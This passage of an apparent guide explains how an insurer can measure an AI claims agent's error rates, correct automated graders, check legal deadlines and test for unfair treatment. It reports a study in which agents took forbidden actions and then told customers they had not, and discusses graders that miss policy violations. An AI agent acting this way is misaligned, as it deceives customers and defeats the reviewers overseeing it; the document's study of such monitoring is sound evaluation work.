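A rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.8% to 4.4%. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. This interval corresponds to about 65 to 350 wrong decisions a month. That is a wide range given that the work took 133 hours.

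The interval is rough because the formula works poorly with few errors, and the payments sample contains only four. For payments alone, the formula gives 0.1% to 3.9%, while Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small counts, gives 0.8% to 5.0%. So the upper limit of 4.4% for all decisions is probably a little low. That interval also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The same uncertainty applies when an examiner compares a sampled error rate with a tolerance threshold.

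A simple random sample of 400 from all 8,000 decisions would contain only about 40 denials. At an 8% error rate, about three of them would be wrong, and the interval for denials would run from zero to about 16%. Sampling 200 denials and 200 payments narrows that interval to about 4% to 12%, but makes the overall figure slightly less precise, at plus or minus 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.6. If the insurer cared only about the overall figure, a sample of about 330 payments and 70 denials would be better, at plus or minus 1.5 points. The equal split seems right for this insurer, because a wrong denial can leave a household without a kitchen, and the agent makes so few denials that a simple random sample could miss the problem.

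The insurer would need four times as many reviews to halve the width of the interval. It can also pool four months of samples, as long as neither the agent nor the mix of claims has changed much.

An agent can still make errors even if a sample of its decisions contains none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An error-free sample of 300 therefore rules out error rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". For an agent that makes 7,200 payments a month, a 1% error rate means 72 wrong payments a month.

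Some errors are discovered only months after the review. A builder may lift the kitchen floor and find a burst pipe where the plumber had reported a slow leak, or a court may reject the insurer's reading of an exclusion. The insurer should then correct the verdict on that file and recalculate the error rate. If 3 more of the 200 sampled denials turn out to be wrong within six months, the error rate for denials rises from 8% to 9.5%. To avoid bias, the insurer has to look for late information on every sampled file, including those where the customer never wrote back. It also has to allow the same waiting time for each month it compares. If it compares March after six months with August after one, the agent will seem to have improved simply because August's late errors have not yet been found.

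### Correcting an automated grader

An automated grader can assess all 8,000 decisions overnight. It is usually a language model with the review standard in its prompt, sometimes combined with a program that checks fixed rules. The grader passes some wrong decisions and flags some correct ones, so the insurer needs to know its sensitivity (the share of wrong decisions it flags) and its specificity (the share of correct decisions it passes). The insurer measures both by running the grader on decisions that people have already reviewed.

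Suppose the grader flags 6% of the month's decisions, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The 6% contains real errors and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 = 3.9%

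In claims, the grader flags 480 decisions, of which about 250 are wrong and 230 are correct. It misses another 62 wrong decisions. The corrected error rate of 3.9% is higher than the reviewers' estimate of 2.6% but within the interval around that estimate, so the two results are consistent.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, the 95% intervals calculated from the raw grades almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracy levels. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

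Grading all 8,000 decisions still leaves uncertainty in the error rate, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample of human reviews. If the insurer uses 400 random reviews only to measure the grader, the corrected error rate of 3.9% has a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way. If it estimates the error rate directly from the same 400 reviews, the margin is about 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues give a general condition for when corrected grades have a smaller margin of error than human reviews alone, and this example doesn't meet it. They also checked seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The grader's advantage is greatest when about half the answers are wrong, and an insurer is unlikely to let an agent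 with that error rate make payments.

### Where the correction breaks down

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on specificity. With the same 6% flagged, lowering specificity from 97% to 95% reduces the estimate from 3.9% to 1.3%. At 93%, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. An insurer that measures specificity on 300 correct decisions knows it only to within about two percentage points, so it could easily get either 3.9% or 1.3%.

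Accuracy figures for graders hide this problem. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of regulated customer service and compared their grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an expert on 120 traces. It was 88% accurate, catching 89% of the runs the expert failed and passing 85% of those the expert passed. Since they had used these traces to refine the grader, it would probably do worse on new ones. Even if it kept these rates, it would flag about 17% of the decisions of an agent whose true error rate was 2.6%, and most of those flags would be false alarms.

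The formula also fails when the grader barely distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. Im's results show that this can happen with a grader that seems dependable. GPT-4.1-mini graded each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98% of the time. Human labellers failed about 43% of the conversations. But the grader passed work they had failed in 39.9% of all conversations, and failed work they had passed in 1.8% (both figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations). This gives a sensitivity of roughly 8% and a specificity of 97%, so the denominator is about 0.04, and dividing by it multiplies every sampling error by about 25.

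In 11 of the 120 labelled conversations, the agent had changed a customer's booking or order when policy forbade it. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6. When Im added the policy document to its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans had found correct in every respect. A simple program with no language model caught all 11 by checking whether the task allowed a change and whether the agent had made one. An insurer can use such a program when the file shows whether a payment is permitted, for example when the policy had lapsed before the loss. On most claims, the question under review is whether to pay, so the program has no known answer to compare the payment with.

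Some of these failures happen because the grader receives too little information. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted known faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A grader that received only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. These faults did not change the reply, so the grader received the same text as for the correct runs and flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, though that result is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Likewise, on the washing machine claim, a grader that received only the letter to the customer could not find the $400 error in the quote.

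A grader that works well on one version of the agent may work badly on the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two graders on two models' answers to maths and biology questions. He measured the graders' quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. In biology, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When he used a single set of human labels to correct both models' grades, one comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a grader's error rates can depend on the agent traces it grades, so an evaluator cannot in general assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another.

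For the hypothetical insurer, this could happen after a routine update. Suppose agent 3.3 writes more polished explanations than agent 3.2, which lowers the grader's sensitivity from 80% to 50%. Suppose also that the true error rate rises from 3.9% to 5%. The grader flags 5.35% of decisions, and correcting that figure with the old sensitivity gives an estimated error rate of 3.1%. The insurer would wrongly conclude that the update had improved the agent. It can avoid this mistake by having people review a new random sample after each change to the agent or the grader.

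### Combining many grades with a few reviews

Prediction-powered inference is a method for using a grader without having to trust it. People review a random sample of the month's decisions, and the grader assesses all of them, including those in the sample. The insurer starts with the reviewers' error rate and uses the grades only to adjust for the luck of the draw. In the version that Fiedler describes, the formula for an error rate is:

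estimated rate = reviewers' rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all decisions − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose reviewers find 17 errors in a simple random sample of 400 decisions, a rate of 4.25%. The grader flags 26 of the same 400, or 6.5%, but only 6% of all 8,000 decisions that month. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more bad decisions than the full month, so the insurer lowers its estimate a little. The weight λ sets the size of this adjustment and depends on how closely the grades follow the reviewers' verdicts. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.25% + 0.5 × (6% − 6.5%) = 4.0%.

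For a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and a true error rate of 3.9%, a λ of 0.5 is close to the best weight. It cuts the margin of error from 1.9 percentage points to about 1.5. Without the grader, the insurer would need about 660 reviews to reach the same precision, so the grader saves about 260 reviews, or nearly 90 hours. If the grades are worthless, the best λ is zero and the estimate is just the error rate the reviewers found. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate remains unbiased even if the grader is biased. By contrast, intervals that treated the machine's predictions as true missed the right answer in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method.

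The insurer can use the method separately for payments and denials, then weight the two results as before. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting cases into groups like this can narrow the intervals considerably. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), it saves a lot of human review when the grader predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others. For example, if the grader is reliable on payment arithmetic but weak on exclusions, the insurer could move reviewers' hours from payments to denials.

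The reviewed sample must come from the decisions whose error rate the insurer wants to know. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the error rate among the human-labelled cases differs from the rate among the rest, as it might if the labels are a year old. The correction with sensitivity and specificity can still work despite such a difference, as long as the grader classifies right and wrong decisions as accurately as it did before. Fiedler's biology results suggest that this is a strong assumption. An insurer that already reviews a random sample every month should probably use prediction-powered inference, and use the sensitivity and specificity correction for periods when it has only old reviews of the same agent.

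### How agents perform on insurance and similar tasks

Without published error rates from insurers, the nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are test tasks with an answer key. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on claims. They correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. All six did worse on medical claims than on other types. Kimi-K2.6, for example, correctly decided whether to pay in 87% of auto cases and 70% of medical ones.

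Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, tested agents as assistants to underwriters of business insurance. Professional underwriters helped design the 300 tasks, which include deciding whether a company qualifies for cover and setting limits and deductibles. The agent had to question a simulated underwriter and search a database in which some tables were out of date or nearly duplicated others. Thirteen models from 2025 gave correct final answers on 30% to 90% of tasks. Success fell by up to 20% when a model had to get the same task right on every one of several attempts. When recommending products, two of the smaller models named ones that were not in the company's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a single score would still not show how often an agent changes its answer on the same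 facts.

CXBench covers insurance, banking, healthcare and three other fields. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 tasks and scored the outcome and the process separately. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of the 840 runs but passed both checks in only 14%. In another 55%, the outcome was right but the agent had failed a required step, such as giving a notice or getting the customer's consent. One rule about the order of steps in insurance tasks accounted for failures in 47 runs. The 14% is low partly because failing any checklist item, however minor, fails the whole process. Regrading 720 of the runs with GPT-6 Astra raised the pass rate only slightly, from 13.9% to 14.7%.

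Agents did much better in a simulated bank. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) gave four models 156 cases under rules that paraphrase EU law on matters such as credit withdrawals, refunds and suspicious transfers. Each model handled every case in five software set-ups, for 3,120 runs in all. Programs scored each run by the agent's actions. Between 87% and 92% of runs were correct, depending on the set-up. Most failures involved dates, such as whether a customer was still within a 14-day withdrawal period.

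Huyut also found that in 26% of the runs with a violation, the agent carried out the forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would record such a run as a correct refusal. The 26% figure comes from an exploratory analysis in which two language models read the messages and a person checked them, so it is less reliable than the other results.

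### Why a benchmark score is not a production error rate

The hypothetical insurer's 2.6% and a benchmark's 26% cannot be compared, because test designers choose tasks hard enough to separate models. In Huyut's first pilot, for example, the models got between 97% and 100% of cases right in every set-up, which left nothing to compare. He then replaced an eleven-section manual with a forty-section one, gave calendar dates instead of numbers of days, combined requests and added a customer who argued back. The score fell to around 90% with the same models and the same bank. Either figure would be a poor guide to a real bank, where some customers resemble those in the pilot and others resemble those in the main test.

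The share of correct decisions also depends on the mix of claims. With Kimi-K2.6's scores, an insurer would expect 85% of payout decisions to be right if nine-tenths of its claims were auto and one-tenth medical, and 78% if it had equal numbers of each. An insurer's agent can also escalate difficult claims, while a benchmark usually counts every task. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring the risks of agents, points out that pass-or-fail scores also leave out the value at stake and the size of the worst losses.

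The software around the model also affects the result. One of Huyut's models got 94% of cases right when a second copy of the model checked its actions, and 82% when it had to search for the rules instead of having them in its prompt. If an insurer picks a model from a benchmark table and connects it to its own claims system, that combination is untested.

Answer keys can be wrong too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that a second, independent program revealed that its original labelling program had matched some of the agents' actions with the results of other actions. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that a later release of tau2-bench includes more than 75 corrections to its airline and retail tasks. An error in the key changes a benchmark score just as a reviewer's mistake changes an insurer's measured error rate, and a few percentage points matter a great deal when the true rate is 2.6%.

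Benchmarks are more useful to an insurer for deciding which files to review. If agents tend to get dates wrong, the hypothetical insurer could group claims separately when the loss occurred within a week of the start or end of cover. A month's 8,000 decisions might include only 60 of these. A random sample of 400 would probably contain about three, but the insurer could review all 60 in 20 hours.

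## Checking decisions against insurance rules and for unfair treatment

An insurer needs a separate check for each legal duty, because a review that checks only whether the agent got the amount right will miss other breaches. For example, the insurer can break the law by paying a claim in full but six weeks late, or by denying a claim for a good reason without telling the customer what the reason was.

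Each US state writes its own rules for handling claims, and many build on models from the NAIC. The *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997) lists unfair practices, such as refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation. The *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997) sets deadlines and minimum standards. The models have no legal force until a state adopts them, and states often change the details.

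### Turning a deadline into a rate

To measure a deadline, the insurer has to define the event that starts the clock, the cases that the duty covers (the denominator) and the breaches among them (the numerator). Under the model regulation, which counts in calendar days, the main duties become these rates:

| Duty | What starts the clock | Denominator | Numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the claim within 15 days | The customer reports the loss | Claims whose 15 days are over | Those with no acknowledgement or payment in time |
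| Answer the customer within 15 days | A message arrives that calls for a reply | Such messages whose 15 days are over | Those with no proper reply in time |
| Accept or deny within 21 days | A properly completed proof of loss arrives | Proofs of loss whose 21 days are over | Those with no decision, and no letter explaining the delay, in time |
| Explain further delay every 45 days | The "initial notification" | 45-day periods that ended with the investigation still open | Those with no letter giving reasons |
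| Pay within 30 days | The insurer accepts that it owes an undisputed amount | Accepted claims whose 30 days are over | Those still unpaid on day 30 |
| Give written reasons for a denial | The insurer denies the claim | All denials | Those with no letter, or with a letter that omits the provision the insurer relied on |

A check on the acknowledgement deadline can easily start from the wrong event. In the model regulation, "agent" means a person or company that represents the insurer, and notice to such an agent counts as notice to the insurer. If a customer phones her local insurance agent on 1 March and the claims system opens a file on 6 March, the insurer has until 16 March to acknowledge the claim. A check that starts from the file's creation date would allow it until 21 March.

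The 21-day deadline starts running only with a proof of loss, the customer's formal statement of the loss. An AI agent that keeps asking for more documents can therefore meet the deadline on every claim while customers wait for months. The model act treats some duplicate paperwork as an unfair practice if it causes unreasonable delay. The insurer should also measure the time from first notice to decision and count how often the agent asks for documents.

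In the 45-day rule, "initial notification" could mean the customer's report of the loss or the insurer's first letter about the delay. Until a lawyer settles the question for each state, counting from the earlier date is safer.

The denominator of the breach rate should contain only claims whose deadline has passed. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive evenly over a 30-day month, and by the end of the month 100 of the 5,000 claims from the first half have missed the 15-day deadline. The breach rate is 2%, but dividing by all 10,000 would give 1%, because the other half have not yet had time to become late. Claims past their deadline should be counted even if they are still open, since the longest delays may be among them.

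An agent that pays within a minute will rarely miss a deadline, so most late decisions are likely to be among the 2,000 claims that the hypothetical insurer's agent escalates each month. If 30 of those decisions are late, the late rate is 0.3% for all 10,000 claims but 1.5% for escalated claims. The insurer should report both rates.

Deadlines also vary between states. Nebraska keeps the model's 15 days for acknowledging a claim, according to the Nebraska Administrative Code's *Failure to acknowledge pertinent communications*. Alaska gives the insurer 10 working days to acknowledge a claim and 15 working days after the proof of loss to accept or deny it, according to the NAIC's *Claims Settlement Provisions* (2024). Ten working days are 14 calendar days without a holiday, so a check built for Nebraska would pass some late acknowledgements in Alaska. The insurer needs a table of deadlines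 by state, with the date each version took effect.

### Washington's new claims rule

The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2026) adopted amendments to 15 sections of its rule on 18 August, which take effect on 18 October, according to the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. The blog reports that the commissioner recognised a move from in-person inspections towards AI, photographs and estimating software. Complaints had risen sharply while the number of car and home claims stayed about the same, but this does not show that the software caused the complaints.

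PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that, under the amended rule, an insurer may not deny a claim without a reasonable investigation or make a determination based solely on a database or estimating software. An insurer can check part of this automatically by searching the traces for claims on which the agent used a pricing tool but never opened a quote, photograph or inspection report. A decision that passes this check may still break the rule, because the agent could have opened the photographs and ignored them.

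The amendments may also change how much a single mistake matters. The earlier version of *Authority and purpose*, in the Washington Administrative Code, treated breaches as unfair practices if they were frequent enough to indicate "a general business practice". A draft of the amendments deleted this phrase. Three insurance trade groups, NAMIC, APCIA and the Northwest Insurance Council (2026), objected that the deletion would set an unreasonably low standard for violations. An insurer in Washington should check the adopted text before deciding how to count a single late letter.

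### What code can check and what needs a person

Code can check dates, amounts and the presence of required text in every case, but people have to judge whether an investigation was reasonable or an explanation was accurate. Many duties, such as those for denial letters, need both kinds of check.

Suppose a program checks all 800 of a month's denial letters and finds 24 that cite no policy provision. Because it checked every letter, this count has no sampling error, and the insurer can correct all 24. The other 776 letters cite a provision, but the program cannot check whether it fits the facts. Reviewers read a random sample of 200 of these and find that 10, or 5%, cite the wrong exclusion. This gives an estimate of about 39 such letters among the 776, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 70.

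Investigations can also be checked partly by a program and partly by a reviewer. The model act requires reasonable standards for prompt investigation but sets no deadline for the first step. The insurer can set its own, such as requiring the agent to request any missing repair report within two days of the first notice, and a program can check every claim against it. A reviewer has to decide questions such as whether the agent should have phoned the plumber about a vague report before denying the claim.

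Exceptions often need judgement too. Under the model regulation, the 21-day deadline does not apply if the insurer has a reasonable basis, supported by specific information, for suspecting that the customer caused the loss fraudulently. If a program excludes every claim flagged for fraud when it calculates the share of deadlines met, an agent that raises too many flags will seem to meet its deadlines more often. The program should count those claims until a person confirms that the exception applies.

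### Payment limits, licences and decisions that need a person

Authority rules determine who may make a decision. The simplest is the agent's payment limit. The payment tool should enforce it, but the insurer should still check the totals afterwards in case someone set the tool up wrongly. Any payment over the limit is a breach, even if the customer was owed the money.

Licences are harder to check because many states require people who adjust claims or sell insurance to hold one, under rules that predate software that can do either job. A lawyer has to decide which work needs a licensed person. A service agent that explains a deductible may be giving information, while one that recommends more cover may be doing work that requires a licence. For work that needs a licensed person, the decision record should name that person, and a program can look up whether the licence was valid in the customer's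 state on the date of the decision.

Some health insurance laws require a qualified person to make certain denials. California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, covers health plans and health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict the use of AI in denying medical care.

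To check compliance with SB 1120, a health insurer would count every denial, delay or change of care based even partly on medical necessity. Each one is a breach if no suitably licensed professional made the decision before the notice went out. A program can check the professional's name, the licence and whether the decision came before the notice, but a doctor who approves 60 proposed denials an hour would pass all three checks. A reviewer would have to judge whether the doctor made the decision or only signed it.

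These health laws do not apply to a claim for a kitchen floor, and the part of Washington's rule that covers databases and estimating software is about evidence. More laws may follow. According to the minutes of a May 2026 meeting of the NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization (D) Working Group* (2026), its chair, Illinois insurance director Ann Gillespie, pointed to emerging legislation on data-driven claims determinations.

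### The 7% and 10% thresholds

State regulators check insurers' compliance partly through market conduct examinations, in which examiners review a sample of files. Under the model act, an insurer breaks the law if it commits a listed practice flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. Under the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*, examiners presume a general business practice if the error rate exceeds 7% for claims or 10% for other practices. In states without this frequency test, each breach can be a separate violation.

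These figures are from the 2017 edition. The NAIC has amended the handbook since, most recently with a pet insurance chapter that a committee adopted in July 2026, according to NAIC minutes (2026). The benchmark still seems to be in use. Insurers told the NAIC this year that examiners do not adhere to it, according to *A New Playbook for Market Conduct*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields of the NAIC's review of examinations.

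Examiners also use 7% in a different sense, as a tolerance level when they draw a sample. For a population of 10,000 claims, the handbook's table gives a first sample of 109 files. If the examiners find three errors or fewer, they can stop, because a population with a true error rate of 7% would produce so few only 4.8% of the time. A fourth error leads to a larger second sample, because four errors in 109 files, though only 3.7%, are too many to rule out a true rate of 7%.

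An insurer can therefore face a second sample even when its true error rate is low. If 2.6% of its files contain an error, the chance of finding four or more such files in a sample of 109 is about 32%. The NAIC warns examiners that they cannot conclude from the first sample that the true rate exceeds 7%, and they need the second sample to establish that.

Suppose the examiners review 200 of the hypothetical insurer's files and find violations in 14. That rate equals the 7% benchmark but does not exceed it, and one more violation would raise it to 7.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 11%, so the true rate could be above or below 7%. If it is 7%, violations affect 560 of the 8,000 claims that the agent decides alone each month. Across the whole interval, the number of affected claims ranges from about 340 to 910.

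The choice of denominator can also determine the result. If 56 denial letters a month omit the reason, the error rate is 7% of the 800 denials but only 0.7% of all 8,000 decisions. Since the duty to give a reason applies only to denials, the insurer should use 7%.

The NAIC also tells examiners not to apply a sample's result to files outside the sampled population, such as those of another branch office. The same caution applies to using results from one version of the agent to judge a new version.

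### Why 7% is a poor target for an agent

An insurer that sets its internal limit at 7% cannot assume that any error rate below it is acceptable. The NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014), a draft revision of the handbook's sampling standards, stated that the thresholds do not create a "safe harbor" in which violations become legally permissible. The handbook's 2017 edition omits that paragraph but states that the tolerance level has little to do with how much error a state will really tolerate.

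Examiners sample claim files because reading them takes time. Sampling still makes sense when they have to judge whether an investigation was reasonable, but a program can check the dates on all 10,000 claims overnight. At the NAIC's May 2026 meeting, the health insurers' representative argued that samples should be statistically valid and follow the handbook. Missouri's insurance director, Angela Nelson, later asked whether sampling was necessary for automated health claims.

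The errors of an automated process also tend to cluster. Suppose a prompt change makes the agent deny every claim under one rarely used clause, including 40 valid claims in a month. Those errors are only 0.5% of the agent's 8,000 decisions that month, so a random sample of 109 would have about a 58% chance of containing none of them. The insurer should therefore break down its error rates by clause, state and agent version.

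It is reasonable to hold agents and people to the same legal threshold, because if regulators accepted fewer errors from agents, insurers might keep work with people who make more mistakes. But meeting that threshold does not justify leaving a known fault in place. For duties that code can check on every case, the hypothetical insurer aims for zero breaches and investigates each one. For duties that need judgement, it estimates the breach rate from a sample and looks for shared causes.

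An insurer also faces more legal risk once it knows about a fault. Under the model act, the penalty is at most $1,000 a violation and $100,000 in total. For 560 violations, the total cap is about $179 a customer. The caps rise to $25,000 and $250,000 if the insurer acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules. A regulator may also suspend the insurer's licence if the insurer knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was breaking the law. An insurer will find it hard to claim that it did not know if its dashboard has shown the breach for three months.

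### Comparing how the agent treats different groups

An agent can meet every deadline and still treat some groups of customers worse than others. In insurance law, unfair discrimination broadly means treating similar customers differently without a legally accepted reason. The insurer can look for signs of it by comparing denials, delays, payments and escalations between groups.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's 8,000 decisions concern 6,000 customers in group A and 2,000 in group B:

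| Type of claim | Group A: denied | Group B: denied |
|---|---|---|
| Slow leaks | 300 of 1,200 (25%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| All other damage | 240 of 4,800 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |
| All claims | 540 of 6,000 (9%) | 260 of 2,000 (13%) |

The agent denies 13% of group B's claims and 9% of group A's. The 95% interval for this 4-percentage-point difference is about 2.4 to 5.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But within each type of claim, the denial rates are the same. The overall rates differ only because more of group B's claims are for slow leaks, which the policy usually excludes.

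This explanation may be legitimate, perhaps because group B lives in older buildings. But the agent decides which claims count as slow leaks. Suppose reviewers find that 200 of group B's 800 "slow leaks" were really burst pipes. At the 25% denial rate for slow leaks, the agent would have denied about 50 of these claims, compared with about 10 at the 5% rate for other damage. Comparing the groups by type of claim would hide the roughly 40 extra denials. When the insurer adjusts for differences between claims, it should use facts that the agent did not determine, such as the age of the building, or have people check the agent's classifications.

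The choice of measure also affects how large the difference looks. Group B's denial rate is 44% higher than group A's. But the agent pays 87% of group B's claims and 91% of group A's, so group B's payment rate is 96% of group A's. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, so the agent passes easily. When the agent pays most claims, this test can miss large relative differences in denial rates.

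The insurer can compare typical waiting times across groups, along with the share of claims in each group that take longer than 21 days. It can also compare the amount paid on each claim with the amount a reviewer considers correct, since comparing average payments alone would mostly show differences in repair costs.

Escalation rates are harder to interpret, because a human reviewer may be more careful than the agent but also slower. Escalation also affects the other comparisons. If the agent escalates more of group B's difficult claims, its own denial rate for group B will fall, even if reviewers then deny those claims. The insurer should also compare final outcomes across all 10,000 claims.

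Error rates are better evidence of unfair treatment than denial rates, because denial rates also count denials that are correct under the policy. But error rates can only be measured on reviewed files, and each group has few of them. In the insurer's monthly sample of 200 denials, about 135 concern group A and 65 group B. Suppose reviewers find 8 wrong denials in each group. The error rate is 6% for group A and 12% for group B, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance. If the same rates continued for four months, there would be 32 errors in 540 denials for group A and 32 in 260 for group B, and chance would be a poor explanation.

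Very small groups can produce alarming percentages. In a letter in the NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers gives the example of one exception in two claims, which is a rate of 50% but concerns a single transaction. The insurer should therefore report counts next to percentages. It should still read the files, because a single denial letter in a language the customer cannot read may be worth correcting regardless of the statistics.

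An insurer can also rerun past claims, as in the test of the agent's stated reasons, but change only the customer's name. Suppose it runs each of 500 claims twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The agent pays 12 claims under the group A name but denies them under the group B name, and does the reverse for 3 claims. If the name had no effect, differences between runs should go both ways about equally, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3.5% of the time. This test can show that the name affects decisions, but it would miss a rule that disadvantages group B through another factor, such as the age of its buildings.

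### Estimating group membership

Insurers often know a customer's age but not their race or religion. One way to estimate race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines US census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For each group, the method multiplies two numbers:

score for a group = share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in this neighbourhood

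Suppose 60% of people with a customer's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. Her neighbourhood contains 0.04% of all people in group B and 0.01% of all people in group A. The scores are 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 for group B and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.004), or about 86%.

This estimate is meant for averages across many customers and will be wrong for some individuals. A surname may come from a spouse, and the method is less certain in mixed neighbourhoods. The insurer should keep the estimates away from the agent and anyone who decides claims.

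Mistakes in the estimates can make a real difference look smaller. If 80% of the customers labelled as group B and 95% of those labelled as group A are labelled correctly, true denial rates of 13% for group B and 9% for group A would appear as 12.2% and 9.2%. The measured gap would be 3 points instead of 4. This assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to denials. In practice, the neighbourhood affects both the label and the risk of a flood or an old pipe, so the measured gap could also be too large.

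### What Colorado and New York require

Colorado's SB 21-169, enacted in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or algorithms that use such data, to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and certain other characteristics. The law covers claims management, as well as marketing, underwriting and pricing. The state's Division of Insurance implements it through rules for particular lines of insurance. Its governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, applied first to life insurers in 2023. In 2025, the division extended the rule to private car insurance and health benefit plans, but not to household insurance.

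The source of the agent's data matters under this law. An agent that reads only the claim form, the policy and a plumber's report uses no outside consumer data. It starts using such data if the insurer adds a fraud score that a supplier calculates from the customer's credit history.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its guidance, Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024. It covers underwriting and pricing but not claims. The department expects insurers to test whether their AI systems or outside consumer data have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If there is such an effect, the insurer has to look for a legitimate and lawful explanation. If it finds one, it still has to search for an alternative that meets the same business need with less effect on the group.

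Neither Regulation 10-1-1 nor the New York letter sets a test for an agent that handles household claims, although general laws against unfair discrimination still apply. The hypothetical insurer can use New York's sequence anyway. Group B has a higher denial rate, and the exclusion for slow leaks may be a legitimate explanation. A less harmful alternative could be for the agent to ask the plumber when the leak began before denying a claim. The insurer could try this for a month and compare the denial rates and the number of wrong denials in both groups.

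## Measuring customer satisfaction, complaints and appeals

A reviewer can tell from the file whether a denial was correct, but not whether the customer understood the letter or phoned three times before giving up. The insurer has to measure what customers say and do to learn this, and each of the usual measures misses some customers.

### What the common measures miss

| Measure | How the insurer calculates it | What it misses |
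|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | Share of survey answers that are 4 or 5 on a five-point scale | Customers who do not answer |
| Net promoter score | Percentage who rate their willingness to recommend the insurer at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 0 to 6 | Whether they are rating the claim, the price or the brand |
| Repeat contact | Share of contacts after which the customer returns about the same matter within seven days | Customers who give up or ask a broker instead |
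| Abandonment | Share of conversations that the customer leaves before getting an answer | Customers who stay and get a wrong answer |
| Requests for a person | Share of conversations in which the customer asks for an employee | Customers who do not know that they can ask |
| Complaint rate | Complaints per 1,000 decisions | Unhappy customers who say nothing |
| NAIC complaint index | The insurer's share of complaints to state regulators, divided by its share of premiums | Complaints that never reach a regulator |
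| Appeal rate | Share of denials that customers formally dispute | Wrongly denied customers who accept the decision |
| Reversal rate | Share of appeals that end in the customer's favour | Errors in denials that nobody appealed |

Net promoter score can stay the same while customers' opinions change a great deal. If 50% of customers give a 9 or 10 and 20% give 6 or less, the score is 30. If those figures change to 30% and 0%, the score is still 30, although the insurer no longer has any unhappy customers.

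The NAIC index compares companies. An insurer with 0.5% of the home insurance premiums in a market and 0.8% of the complaints has an index of 1.6, against an average of 1. But the index covers a whole line of business for a year, so it cannot separate the agent's work from that of employees. It also varies widely by chance for small companies. An insurer that expects four complaints a year has about an 11% chance of receiving seven or more, which would put its index at 1.75 or higher.

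### When customers stop asking

Companies with service agents often report the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that the agent handles without a person. A high rate can mean that the agent solves most problems or that customers can't reach a person.

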